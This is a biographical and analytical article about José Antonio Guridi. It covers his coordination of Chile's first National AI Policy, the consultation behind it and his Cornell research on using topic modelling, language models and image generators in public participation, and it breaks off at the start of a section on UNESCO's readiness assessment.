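# José Antonio Guridi: Chile's National AI Policy and Research on AI in Government

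## Education, government posts and the move to Cornell

José Antonio Guridi, who publishes as Jose A. Guridi, is a Chilean industrial engineer who works on how governments deal with new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. As an adviser at Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Ministry of Science), he coordinated the writing of the country's first National AI Policy, published in October 2021. In 2022 he began a PhD in information science at Cornell University. He then studied how governments write AI policies, starting with Chile's.

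Most of the dates come from Guridi's *Curriculum Vitae*. Documents from other bodies confirm his master's degree, his first two government posts and his part in the AI policy. The CV is the only source for his later post as head of a ministry unit and his work as a delegate to two international committees.

### Engineering and the Atacama observatories

Guridi studied at Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile, in Santiago, from 2011 to 2018. He took a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering, with minors in innovation, public policy and communications, and a master's in industrial and systems engineering, which he began in 2016.

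His first research was about telescopes in the Atacama Desert in northern Chile, which has a large share of the world's astronomical observatories, many of them international projects. Scholars of science policy use the term "natural laboratory" for a place like this, whose geography gives the host country an advantage in some branch of science. Guridi and Julio Pertuzé, an engineer at the same university, presented a first version of the work at a conference in Atlanta in 2017. Sebastian Pfotenhauer, of the Technical University of Munich, joined them for the later versions.

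Guridi, Pertuze and Pfotenhauer (2020) published the finished paper, *Natural laboratories as policy instruments for technological learning and institutional capacity building*, in the journal *Research Policy*. They asked how a host country can build technical skill and stronger institutions at home from a natural laboratory it uses with international partners. From an in-depth case study of the Atacama cluster, they developed a framework of institutional, knowledge, infrastructure, economic and social-capital "spillovers", meaning effects that reach beyond the observatories themselves. They then examined how Chile had gained or missed each type.

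They found that the spillovers depend on one another, and that some gains come with losses elsewhere. A government therefore cannot just host telescopes and wait for the benefits. The paper recommends that host countries set their terms early, for instance through formal rules on local participation or regular renegotiation with the foreign partners. Otherwise the site may become an enclave that those partners dominate, and the host country may end up more dependent than before.

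That warning came late to the project. Guridi, Pertuzé and Pfotenhauer (2018), in *Laboratorios naturales*, an abstract for a congress of engineering students, covered only institutional, cultural and innovation spillovers. It advised favouring the spillovers that set off others, strengthening local ones through the agreements with foreign partners, and keeping institutions steady because the benefits take time. It did not mention enclaves or dependency, which both appeared in the paper's conclusion two years later. A single, extreme case can show how a country loses such benefits, but not how often this happens or whether early bargaining would prevent it. The 2020 paper is suitably careful, saying that host countries "can—and arguably should" design strategies of this kind.

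### Two ministries

Guridi's first government job, in 2018 and 2019, was as an adviser in the Economy of the Future Unit of the Ministry of Economy, Development and Tourism. Pertuzé led the unit in 2018, according to Fundación Chile (2026), a public-private innovation foundation that made him its president in 2026. The dates suggest that Guridi went to work for his co-author, though this is not stated explicitly in either man's biography.

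The unit's main project in this field, the Data Observatory, grew directly out of the astronomy research. Pertuzé, Guridi and three others described it in an article in *Efectos de la digitalización en el trabajo* (2019), an issue of the University of Chile's computer science magazine, Revista Bits de Ciencia. The Ministry of Economy was setting it up with other ministries, companies and universities as a private-law foundation that would acquire large datasets "of global value" and make them available for analysis. The article's criteria for judging a dataset are its scientific, social and technological merit, and then what people can learn from the difficulties of using it, such as its volume, its flaws and the rules that govern it.

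Astronomy came first for practical reasons. The article cites a forecast that observatories in Chile would produce 16.5 petabytes of data a year by 2021. Most of them release their data openly after an 18-month embargo, and privacy law is not an obstacle because the data describe no private person. The skills are also useful in other fields. Software for recognising objects in astronomical images had already helped to detect fare evasion on public transport and identify tumours. The five co-authors end by urging Chile to be more than a producer of data for others, the same worry about enclaves, now taken up in a government project. One of them, Aisén Etcheverry, then ran the state's research funding agency and later became Minister of Science.

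The by-line of that article already lists Guridi as an adviser at the Ministry of Science, which matches his CV, where he is on the ministry's Future Team from 2019 to 2020. The two ministries do related work. The law that created the newer Ministry of Science, *Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación* (Diario Oficial, 2018), puts it in charge of research, research-based innovation and the training of highly qualified people. The Ministry of Economy is responsible for business development, entrepreneurship and innovation within firms.

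The Ministry of Science had only just been set up when Guridi arrived. Congress had passed the law creating it in 2018, and the president appointed the first minister, Andrés Couve, that December. The undersecretariat, which does the ministry's administrative work, opened on 1 October 2019. According to the ministry's first annual report, *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2019*, the undersecretariat had 34 staff at the end of that year, plus nine people on fee contracts. It was still looking for a building. In the same months, the ministry consulted the public on a general science policy, and 1,027 people took part. Some attended meetings run by the ministry, while others met in their own groups and submitted their conclusions through a website, and the AI policy would later use both formats.

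The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that compares and coordinates their policies, listed Guridi as a member of its network of AI experts. Its profile *José Antonio Guridi*, from his time at the Ministry of Science, credits him with "leading the creation" of that policy. On his current website, Guridi writes that he "coordinated" the policy's development, which is a more modest claim and probably a more accurate one for an adviser. If the years in his CV are right, he had also left the ministry by the time the government published the policy.

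He returned to the Ministry of Economy, where he headed the Future and Social Adoption of Technology Unit in 2021 and 2022. In those years he also sat on the council of Innova Chile, the innovation arm of the state development agency CORFO. According to his CV, he was also a member of an OECD working group on national AI policies (2020–2021) and a delegate to the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy (2021–2022) and its Working Party on AI Governance (2022). His OECD profile supports his place in the expert network but does not mention the two delegate posts, which would have begun after it was written.

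Pertuzé served as Undersecretary of Economy and Smaller Enterprises, a post directly below the minister, from 2020 until his resignation took effect on 11 March 2022, a date that Diario Oficial (2022) confirms. Guridi's time as head of a unit in the same ministry fell largely or wholly within that term. Guridi coordinated the drafting of Chile's AI policy, and Pertuzé held high office in the government that adopted it. When they write together about how the policy was made, they therefore know things about the process that no outsider could easily learn, but they also have an interest in its reputation.

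### GobLab UAI

GobLab UAI, the public innovation laboratory of the School of Government at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, also worked on AI in government during these years. María Paz Hermosilla directs the lab, which launched a project on ethical, responsible and transparent algorithms in 2020 with funding from the innovation laboratory of the Inter-American Development Bank. Índice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* describes the results. The project worked with ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, to produce standard terms for government bodies that buy AI or data science services, including requirements on transparency, fairness and data protection. With the Council for Transparency, the lab surveyed more than 800 public organisations about the algorithms they used and tested a draft guide by applying it to seven algorithms in four of those organisations. The final version was published in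 2023.

A second phase introduced a standard form for agencies to describe how their algorithms work and a tool for measuring statistical bias. The Chilean finance ministry's release *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable* reports that the state pensions institute had worked with the university to check a predictive model for bias, and that the social security regulator planned similar checks on its handling of medical leave claims. At the launch, Hermosilla described the tools as part of the action plan of the National AI Policy.

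Guridi's tie to the lab is indirect. Hermosilla belonged to the expert group for the National AI Policy while he was coordinating the policy. In a June 2020 release carried by Mediabanco, the Ministry of Science introduced her as a member of the group and announced that she would speak in a webinar on AI and gender, part of a weekly series during the public consultation. The algorithms project began while Guridi was an adviser at the ministry, which was also a partner in the project.

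The available evidence suggests that Guridi was an official whose policy process included GobLab's director, and not a member of the lab. His CV lists no post at GobLab or anywhere else at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, and neither does the version dated 23 January 2026 (Guridi, 2026). *News & Updates*, his log of talks, classes and papers from October 2023 to March 2026, records teaching at several Chilean universities but no work with GobLab. The finance ministry and Índice Latam do not name him in their accounts of the lab's projects. An informal collaboration might not appear in these documents.

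### Cornell

In 2022, Guridi left government for Cornell's doctoral programme in information science and co-founded Foresight, a consultancy in Chile. His adviser, Cristobal Cheyre, chairs his doctoral committee, whose other members are Qian Yang and Malte Ziewitz. Cheyre and Yang have written papers with him, but his CV lists no publications with Ziewitz.

The move also changed his methods. On an earlier version of his website, Guridi describes starting out as an engineer and turning to qualitative research, which studies people and institutions through sources such as interviews and observation. He calls himself "bilingual", meaning that he can follow the technical details of a system and explain them to the officials who must make rules for it. His research at Cornell covers AI in public consultation and in the design of public spaces. He studied the Chilean policy first, and in 2022 he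 took a paper on its open consultation, co-authored with Pertuzé and Cheyre, to a graduate conference at Harvard. As far as Guridi's CV and Pertuzé's biography show, Cheyre was the only one of the three without a government post in Chile that would give him a stake in the result.

He also taught a course on management and behaviour in firms at Universidad Católica in 2020 and 2021, while he was still in government, and he now teaches in its law school's programmes on privacy and on AI and law. He has mentored two master's students there, including Catalina Zamora, who finished a thesis in December 2023 on using language software to manage public deliberation, a subject close to his own.

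He passed his candidacy exam at Cornell in May 2025, after which doctoral students in the United States mainly have the dissertation left to complete, and received a master's degree in information science the same year. As of May 2026, the newest entries on his website still described him as a PhD candidate.

For 2025–2026 he held a data science fellowship at Cornell's Qualitative and Interpretive Research Institute. His project is about how qualitative researchers think about AI in their own work, and he sought out both people who use it and people who avoid it. As part of the fellowship, he offered two workshops in March 2026 on the state of AI for qualitative research. In 2025, a separate grant from the institute funded a study of why people explore and choose particular AI tools for involving more of the public in designing urban spaces.

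## Coordinating Chile's first National AI Policy

Work on the National AI Policy began in the first half of 2019, the year Guridi moved from the Ministry of Economy to the Ministry of Science. Staff at those two ministries and at the General Secretariat of the Presidency compared other countries' published AI strategies. They also counted more than 30 AI projects that Chilean public services were designing or running. Andrés Couve, the Minister of Science, took the findings to President Sebastián Piñera, and in August 2019 Piñera told Couve's ministry to write a national policy with an action plan.

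### Experts and roundtables

In September, Couve convened ten experts to help with the basic document, according to the ministry's consultation draft of the *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. He then added two academics who had led a Senate committee's report on Chile's need for an AI strategy. In the final version, the ministry gave the initial number of experts as 12, but it listed only 12 people in all, so the draft is probably right. About half of the 12 were computer scientists or engineers. The others included two economists, two lawyers and Hermosilla of GobLab UAI. A parallel committee of officials grew to 12 ministries and five other public bodies, including the judiciary.

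At this stage the ministry planned to rely on experts and launch the policy in April 2020, according to the OECD's *Policy Navigator*, a database of government measures on AI. Mass protests over inequality began in October 2019, and the pandemic followed a few months later. These events delayed the launch, which gave the ministry time to involve the public.

The ministry published a provisional outline of the policy and invited anyone to discuss all or part of it. As with the general science policy, groups organised their own roundtables and reported online, this time through a questionnaire, according to the OECD's entry *Chilean Participation Process on AI*. More than 1,300 people took part in 70 of these roundtables. The ministry then ran 69 regional roundtables with 400 people, covering every region. It also held 15 webinars with 28 speakers, half of them women.

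Civil society made up 36% of participants in the self-organised roundtables, while academics were the largest group in the regional ones, at 39%. Industry made up about a third of both. The regional roundtables averaged about six people each, and the self-organised ones nearly 20. Officials used the written results to prepare the draft, and Guridi later analysed them by computer at Cornell.

### How many people took part

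The roundtables involved about 1,700 people. The government's published totals are several times higher because they include the webinar audience. The ministry gave two figures for that audience in the final policy, 5,300 in the summary and 6,600 a few pages later, without explaining the difference.

In its report on the public consultation, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), the ministry claimed "more than 7,000" participants in the two committees and the roundtables. Those groups alone could not have reached that number, but adding the lower webinar figure to the roundtable figure gives exactly 7,000. The decree *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021) gives a total of "more than 8,000" that explicitly covers the roundtables and the online seminars. That fits the higher webinar figure, which would bring the sum to 8,300.

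The 1,700 people at the roundtables are a better guide to the size of the deliberation than either total. Someone could attend a webinar without helping to shape the policy, and the ministry may have counted people who attended several webinars more than once.

### The consultation and the final text

The ministry opened the draft for comment from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021. It received 209 replies, so this stage was far smaller than the roundtables. Of the respondents, 71% were men, 87% had finished a university degree and half lived in the Santiago region. Nobody from three of Chile's regions replied, including Antofagasta, where several of the observatories from Guridi's first research are located.

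The ministry revised the draft in response to the replies. Some respondents thought that listing technological infrastructure before talent meant equipment mattered more than people. The ministry had not intended a ranking, but it moved talent to the front. It also added an objective on training for all workers and promised to push a pending bill on personal data, drawing on the European Union's data protection rules. It reduced the guiding principles from six to four, mainly by merging those on safety, inclusion and society.

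About 87% of those who answered the question agreed with the draft's general objective, which was to empower the country to use and develop AI while encouraging debate on its ethical, legal, social and economic consequences. The ministry printed this figure in the final policy, correctly labelled as a result for the draft, but the objective had changed by then. The final objective is to place Chile at the global forefront of AI, with research and innovation that build new capacities in business, universities and the state. It keeps a reference to "opportunity and responsibility" but no longer mentions encouraging debate. The 87% is therefore weak evidence of support for the policy that Chile adopted.

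On 24 June 2021 a committee of ministers agreed to propose the policy to the president and to oversee its execution. Piñera and Couve signed the decree on 20 September. The ministry launched the policy on 28 October, and the official gazette printed it on 3 December.

### What the policy committed Chile to

Under the ten-year policy, Chile's goal is to be above the OECD average in AI and the most advanced country in Latin America and the Caribbean by 2031. When the ministry wrote this, Chile was 47th in an international index of governments' readiness for AI, second in the region to Uruguay, which was 42nd.

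The text has three themes. "Enabling factors" covers talent, infrastructure and data. "Development and adoption" is about who makes and uses AI in universities, business, the state and civil society. The third theme, on ethics, law and regulation, also covers work, consumer protection, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender. The ministry called it probably the most mixed of the three.

For specific measures, one has to turn to the *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, which lists about 180 initiatives, each with a responsible body, a starting year and a status. Three of the firmer ones were on regulation:

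- The National Consumer Service, the state's consumer protection agency, would issue a circular in 2022 on good practice for businesses that use AI with their customers.
- The Ministry of Economy would study and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a new technology under a regulator's supervision for a limited time.
- The Ministry of Science would convene a working group to sort uses of AI by how critical they are, and to decide what safeguards each class needs.

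All three had the status "confirmed", meaning that the responsible body had agreed to do the work. Most of the plan's initiatives, more than 100, were only "recommendations", which the ministry defined as participants' proposals that the responsible body had not confirmed. About 36 were confirmed, another 36 or so were under way, and two were complete. Several of those under way, such as the 5G auctions and a feasibility study for a submarine cable to Asia, were connectivity projects that would have gone ahead without an AI policy.

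The firm commitments were also unevenly spread. All 19 measures on intellectual property and culture were confirmed, but the only one confirmed of the 13 on work was a system to guide workers into new occupations. The proposal to put the personal data bill on the fastest track through Congress was also just a recommendation. The ministry had added support for the bill to the policy after the consultation, but the president's office had not committed to the timetable.

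### Guridi's part in it

The credits in the draft and the final text are the best evidence of Guridi's role. The draft lists him as the sole coordinator and one of six writers, all from the ministry's Future Team. The other writers are Demián Arancibia, Carlos Ávila, María José Caro, Natalia González and Andrea Rivera. The final policy and the action plan list Guridi and Ávila as coordinators and add a seventh writer, Jacinta Girardi.

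According to his CV, Guridi was working at the Ministry of Economy in 2021. Most likely, he led the work up to the draft, Ávila took over some or all of the coordination for the final stage, and the credits cover the whole period. He could also have stayed involved from his new post, since the ministry sat on the committee of officials and was responsible for several measures, including the sandboxes.

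The president ordered the policy, Couve was the responsible minister, and Guridi coordinated the work, but that did not make him its author. The experts, other ministries and roundtables all supplied material, and the credits don't show who wrote which part.

Some of Guridi's earlier interests do appear, though. The reference list includes his 2020 paper on the Atacama observatories. The plan has a working group on natural laboratories, counts the Data Observatory among its projects and proposes a search for AI business opportunities based on Chile's natural advantages. Others in government also supported these ideas, so they cannot be attributed to him alone, but they show how far the thinking behind his first research had become official policy.

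### What the critics said

The most detailed outside criticism came from Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation that works across Latin America. Hernández, Canales and de Souza (2022) compared how Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay had involved the public in their AI strategies in *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America*. They sent six criteria to participants in each country and filled the gaps from official documents.

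Chile's consultation did well on some points. It was open to everyone, gave respondents 42 days to comment, and drew 209 replies, compared with 43 participants in an earlier consultation on cybersecurity.

The process did worst on accountability, where Hernández and colleagues found nothing to rate positively. The ministry published the consultation replies but did not explain to participants why it accepted or rejected their proposals, and nobody could trace a change in the final text to a particular contribution. The roundtable discussions were not public. One informant objected that the questions were highly suggestive and so invited agreement, which is another reason to be careful with the approval figures. The ministry also did nothing specific to include blind people or speakers of indigenous languages.

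The informants complained that the policy treated AI mainly as a matter of economic growth and investment, and neglected the social and cultural points raised at the roundtables. They also thought it dealt with data protection superficially, as a side issue.

The study relies on few people. Its acknowledgements name three for Chile, one of whom worked for Derechos Digitales. But much of the criticism can be checked against the ministry's documents, and most of that holds up. The ministry's consultation report, published four months before the study, describes, objective by objective, the suggestions the ministry accepted. This is more feedback than many consultations provide, but the report does not link changes to contributors or explain why the ministry rejected proposals. The critics were a little harsh about data protection, given the passage the ministry added after the consultation,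 but the bill's weak status in the action plan supports their broader point.

### How Guridi judged the process

In October 2022, Guridi took a paper to Harvard titled *Re-centering the social through open participation processes*. The title summarises his case for the Chilean approach, which is that open participation can bring social concerns back to the centre of AI policy.

He developed the argument with Pertuzé and Cheyre for a conference in Atlanta in May 2023. Their abstract is about why some AI policies outlast the governments that write them. The listed title, *Transitioning between Gimmicky and Adaptive approaches to AI Policy*, suggests a contrast between policies made for show and policies that can change with circumstances. The abstract itself uses neither "gimmicky" nor "adaptive" and has an earlier title, *Building resilient technology policy through public participation*.

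Guridi and his two co-authors reconstructed the process from 2019 to 2022 using interviews, official documents and transcripts from the roundtables, and they disclose that they also took part in it. In the final policy, the ministry presented public participation as part of the design, but Guridi and colleagues write that the process began as a "top-down, expert-driven" one and changed because of the protests and the pandemic, as groups outside government demanded a say. The authorities then reduced the expert committee to a consultative role. Some specialists complained about the involvement of lay people, and the government replied that the division between experts and non-experts was false.

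They argue that the two rounds of participation built trust and gave the public more accountability, because people could first propose content and then check how officials had used it. This is hard to reconcile with the findings of Derechos Digitales, since people could see the draft in the second round but not what had happened to their own proposals. The abstract gives the number of participants as about 10,000, but the official counts come to only about 8,500, even with the higher webinar figure and all the consultation replies.

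Guridi and colleagues' main claim is that participation made the policy more resilient. Mexico and Argentina had each published an AI strategy in a government's last year, and the next government dropped it. Chile's policy also came out in a government's final months, but the administration that took office in March 2022 continued to implement it. They attribute this to broad consensus behind the policy, citing nearly 90% approval in the consultation. That figure comes from 209 self-selected people responding to a draft objective that the ministry later rewrote.

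The policy survived, but one case is not enough to show that participation was the reason. Continuity among the people involved may have mattered just as much. Etcheverry, Guridi's co-author on the Data Observatory article, had served on the policy's expert committee before she became Minister of Science in the new government.

### The update and the policy today

Etcheverry presented the updated National AI Policy at the presidential palace on 2 May 2024, alongside Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture (UNESCO, 2024). The government released a new action plan and a proposed AI law on the same day. The changes followed UNESCO's assessment of how ready Chile was to govern AI. The updated policy appeared in the official gazette in January 2025.

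Guridi seems to have been linked to this stage too, through Foresight Consulting (2024), apparently the firm he had co-founded two years earlier. The firm gathered information for the assessment and worked with the ministry on ideas for the update. Its consultants also said broad participation had helped the first policy outlast a change of government. This is the same argument as in the 2023 abstract, and it comes from a firm with an interest in the policy's success, so it adds little independent support.

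The 2024 version appears still to be current in late 2026. Some measures from the first action plan have produced results. The consumer agency adopted its circular in 2022, as planned, and ChileCompra updated its guidance on buying AI in March 2026. The OECD's page *Proceso de participación para contribuir con la Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* lists both among Chile's measures.

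## Research at Cornell on AI in public consultation and design

At Cornell, Guridi went back to the texts from the roundtables he had helped to organise. The Ministry of Science had no budget for analysing them. Two interns sorted the regional results by hand, and senior officials reviewed their work. The whole analysis took a team of five, none of them an expert in computer science, about four months.

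Guridi, Pertuze and Zamora (2024), in *Supporting Participation Processes Using NLP in Constrained Resources Settings*, asked whether simple, free software could have found the same main topics. Zamora was the master's student whose thesis Guridi had mentored. The paper is about natural language processing (NLP), software that sorts, summarises or otherwise analyses human language. The researchers worried that some officials with too much to read keep only the contributions that fit their own beliefs, or dismiss the public's input without a proper explanation, and that people then lose trust in the process.

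### Topic modelling on the roundtable texts

The team used Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a 2003 topic modelling method that finds recurring themes in a set of texts based on which words occur together.

LDA relies on a very simple model of writing. Each document is a mixture of topics, and each topic is a list of words with a probability for each word. One contribution might be 70% about data protection and 30% about schools. To produce a word, the model picks a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic's list. The probability of a word in a document is therefore a sum over all the topics:

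p(word | document) = Σ p(topic | document) × p(word | topic)

Only the words are known, so the software has to estimate both probabilities on the right. One common procedure first assigns every word to a topic at random. It then goes through the texts many times, reassigning each word, usually to a topic that is already common in that document and already contains the same word elsewhere. After enough rounds, words such as "privacy" and "consent" tend to end up together. The method ignores word order, so a call for stricter privacy rules can look the same as an objection to them. It also produces only lists of words, and people have to decide what each list means.

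Guridi and his co-authors first removed very common Spanish words. They then merged the 2,689 rows of data into 419 longer documents, grouped by sub-theme, because some answers had fewer than ten words. They ran LDA separately on the self-organised and regional roundtables, trying between 2 and 30 topics for each. They checked the results in order of coherence score, which measures how closely a topic's main words are related in meaning. They rejected any set whose topics were too broad or overlapped, and chose 10 topics for the self-organised roundtables and 27 for the regional ones.

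Two researchers then read the keywords and the three most typical documents for each of the 37 topics, and agreed on a sentence to describe each topic. They read 111 of the 419 documents (26.5%). A third researcher, who had policymaking experience, adjusted the sentences to fit the language of AI policy. Finally, the team compared the topics with the 26 objectives in the ministry's draft.

The topics matched 20 of the 26 objectives, or 77%. Participants had never discussed three of the other six, so no analysis of the texts could have found them. LDA missed the remaining three even though participants had discussed them. Excluding the three undiscussed objectives gives 20 out of 23, or 87%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The regional texts alone covered 19 of the 23, and the self-organised ones alone covered 18.

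### How far to trust the 87%

The benchmark was a draft that Guridi had coordinated. The test therefore measures agreement with the officials and cannot show whether they had understood the public correctly. Any concern they had overlooked could appear only as a topic with no matching objective, and the team left the two such topics out of the calculation.

The people who named the topics and matched them to objectives also knew what the policy said. Later work in Britain suggests how much such knowledge can matter. According to the UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), the department's software found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found independently. When officials instead started from the software's list and corrected it, the figure was 90%. The two tests used different consultation questions, which may explain part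 of the gap, but the Chilean 87% is more comparable to the second figure.

A match was also easier because the ministry had collected the contributions under the policy's own themes and sub-themes, and the team merged them along the same lines, so the data already had much of the policy's structure before the software ran. In addition, one topic from the self-organised roundtables was so broad that it matched 11 objectives, about a third of the 32 matches that the paper's averages imply for those roundtables.

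The saving in work is also uncertain. The 26.5% figure excludes the time spent comparing sets of topics and checking the objectives that LDA had missed, and the paper does not report how long the new procedure took.

Guridi and colleagues write that the topics were too general to yield specific policies, and that LDA can complement officials' work but not replace their judgement or accountability. The study supports this limited use. LDA could have given a ministry with no money and messy data a reasonable overview of the main subjects much sooner, but someone would still have had to read the contributions to learn what people wanted done.

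### What language models have changed

LDA is now mostly of historical interest for this task. Large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, can read responses as connected text, describe their themes in sentences and then label each one. The Department for Transport built its tool with the Alan Turing Institute and had used it on 200,000 responses by 2025. In its tests, a method using only language models outperformed methods that combined them with older machine learning. The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

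Another British tool, Consult, is meant for use across government. For the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people checked the themes Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses about disability benefits and employment support. The evaluators used a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a theme is missing or wrongly added. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, and two reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other. The reviewers could see Consult's choices before making their own, which probably raised its score. The government's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), describes a waiting list in July 2026 and a full rollout planned for 2027.

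The newer systems can also be much more specific than LDA. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 4,322 submissions on a planned EU consumer law and support each topic with a word-for-word quotation. They found that 99.1% of the quotations matched the originals. The model also identified concerns outside the seven categories it was given, such as age verification. The model can still put a genuine quotation under the wrong topic, but an official can check this in seconds.

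Deciding how to group what people said still takes judgement. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same 1,260 comments on a US food aid rule. All four were about 93–96% accurate in identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But one model sorted the comments into 137 themes on average and another into 237, and the models' labels overlapped very little. Some of the difference is only in wording, but a ministry that checked only whether comments were for or against the rule would not notice that its choice of model had changed the list of issues. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle at Cambridge similarly tried four ways of analysing 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them, so people have to decide.

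In *AI to Support Policymaking*, Guridi lists a 2025 conference paper with Eunji Kim on using language models to analyse incident reports. He, Pertuzé and Miguel Mondaca are also using language models to study whether UNESCO's readiness assessments influence national AI policies.

### What politicians and public servants want

When Guridi began this research, few governments used NLP in consultations, although the software had been available for years. In *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024) looked inside government for the reasons. Civic participation here means the processes by which people and organisations outside government influence a policy. The paper was published in 2025 in the proceedings of CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work.

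They interviewed seven politicians, meaning political appointees heading government institutions, and 13 public servants, who design and run policies. The interviews were in Spanish and lasted about an hour. Each person described at least one participation process from start to finish, and then how they had used NLP or might use it. Four people in each group had used NLP.

The two groups had very different things on their minds. The paper gives percentages, from which the number of people follows:

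| Subject raised in the interview | Politicians (of 7) | Public servants (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Motive: increasing legitimacy | 7 (100%) | 3 (23%) |
| Motive: managing power | 6 (86%) | 0 (0%) |
| Motive: reducing workload | 1 (14%) | 13 (100%) |
| Risk: errors in the analysis | 0 (0%) | 6 (46%) |
| Safeguard: outsiders can replicate the results | 5 (71%) | 1 (8%) |
| Safeguard: human validation | 1 (14%) | 9 (69%) |

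Guridi and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in whose approval each group needs. Politicians depend on the public, so they wanted a process that looked fair, modern and open to outside checks. Public servants answer to superiors who expect quick results, so they wanted help with the reading. They also expected to work with the software directly, which made them more alert to its mistakes and to the possibility of being replaced by it.

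One politician described using topic modelling during the pandemic. Prominent critics were attacking the government's proposals, so officials gathered views from a much wider group and based a reopening plan on the analysis. The politician thought the plan might have failed without the legitimacy this gave it. In another case, politicians rejected NLP for a large education consultation because they thought the teachers' unions would not accept it. They preferred to consult fewer people and analyse the responses manually.

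Several politicians trusted the software because, as one put it, NLP tools were "not interpreting, only processing data". That reason is doubtful, since in Guridi's own topic-modelling study the researchers chose the number of topics, named the topics and reworded them to sound like policy. Some public servants feared that politicians would present a result as neutral just because a machine had produced it.

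### Why nobody takes charge

Neither group could say clearly who should promote these tools or deal with the harm if they went wrong. Four of the seven politicians said that policymakers, meaning the public servants, resisted change. Four of the 13 public servants complained of a lack of leadership from politicians. They said they had no time to try new tools and no support to learn about them. As a result, staff cannot learn about the tools without support from their superiors, who see no reason to support something that nobody has shown them.

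The authors suggest that this lack of clear responsibility "might have caused" the low use of NLP. This is plausible, but more of the interviewees mentioned ordinary obstacles, with 13 of the 20 citing a lack of knowledge and 11 citing bureaucracy. One public servant had spent more than a year trying to buy a bulk email service because a monthly licence did not fit the purchasing rules, a problem that clearer responsibility might not solve.

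The sample is another reason for caution. The first interviewees were contacts of an author who had served in government in Chile, almost certainly Guridi, and they suggested others. Nine of the 20 interviewees came from the two ministries where he had worked. All three Uruguayans were public servants, so the findings about politicians apply only to Chile. There were only seven politicians, so each accounts for 14 percentage points. The figures count people who brought up a subject, not those who would have agreed if asked. The large differences are probably real for this group, such as the one on workload, which all 13 public servants but only one of the seven politicians brought up. The authors expect the findings to hold in other democracies, which is more than 20 interviews can support.

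They also note that most of the findings do not reflect recent language models. These models have made the technical side easier. The British government has dealt with part of the responsibility problem by having a central team build Consult while the officials running each consultation approve its themes. This gives public servants the human check that most of those interviewed asked for.

### Image generators and park design

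Guridi has also studied public participation in the design of parks in Los Angeles. Landscape architects often struggle to turn what residents tell them into a design, especially across cultures. He and his colleagues tested whether AI image generators could help.

*Image Generative AI to Design Public Spaces* (Guridi, Cheyre and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with eight immigrants from Mexico, El Salvador and Chile about Puente Hills, a former landfill that is to become a park. Over six months, a team of landscape architecture students and professors turned the transcripts into prompts for the image generator Dream Studio. When they then discussed the experience among themselves, they saw the tool as a faster way to turn words into pictures, but worried that biased images could reinforce stereotypes and harm underrepresented communities. The immigrants did not help make the images,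 so the study is about what designers thought of the tool.

For the next study, *From Fake Perfects to Conversational Imperfects*, Guridi, Hwang and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine residents, all second-generation immigrants aged 18 to 35, about improving River Garden Park. One researcher asked the questions while an assistant typed prompts and showed the images as they appeared. Participants first described a happy memory of a park, then a public space they liked. Finally, they chose a photograph of River Garden Park and changed it. The team moved on when the participant was satisfied, had nothing more to say, or had seen three attempts without improvement.

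Accurate images often ended the conversation. One woman said an image was exactly like the playground she remembered and, when pressed, added only that the sand had been more yellow. The authors call such images "fake perfects". Faulty images gave people something to correct. When the generator mixed up the sports fields another woman remembered, she explained where each one belonged and where she used to stand. A third participant could not think of anything that reflected her Mexican heritage until a mural in one of the images reminded her of her mother's stories about her hometown.

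The faults helped only when the interviewer knew what to ask next, and some could do harm. Team members thought many images looked idealised and American. One man who had never been to Mexico got a picture full of cacti, which matched his idea of the country. The picture led to a good discussion of where that idea came from, but in a less careful interview the stereotype might have gone into the design unquestioned.

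Guridi and colleagues also report that people described spaces in more detail than in the earlier interviews, which had used no images. This is weak evidence that the images made the difference, because the earlier participants were first-generation immigrants talking about a different park. The researchers themselves judged which conversations were rich, and they do not show that the park's design improved. The method is also slow, with two staff members for each participant. *WeDesign* (2025) describes a similar use of live image generation in Montréal workshops with residents and local experts, a format that could reach more people at once.

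Guridi has also worked on AI and health. He is the second of six authors on *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026), a paper for CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. The team interviewed 24 experts and analysed more than 100 policy documents. They compare chatbots used for emotional support to nutritional supplements, over-the-counter drugs, yoga instructors and primary care providers, which differ in the benefits they guarantee and in who is responsible for delivering those benefits.

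## Advice to governments and views on regulating AI

Alongside his doctorate, Guridi advises governments and international organisations, partly through Foresight, the consultancy he co-founded in 2022. There he worked with Pertuzé and Pilar Trivelli on a 2023 assessment for UNESCO of how ready Chile was for AI. He has since worked on similar assessments in seven other countries and, with Trivelli, written a report for the Inter-American Development Bank on regulatory sandboxes.

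### How UNESCO assesses a country

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which sets out principles for AI and steps for governments to put them into practice. Some governments were much better prepared to do this than others, so the Recommendation also directed UNESCO to develop a way for each country to assess its readiness. UNESCO launched this method, the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), in December 2022.

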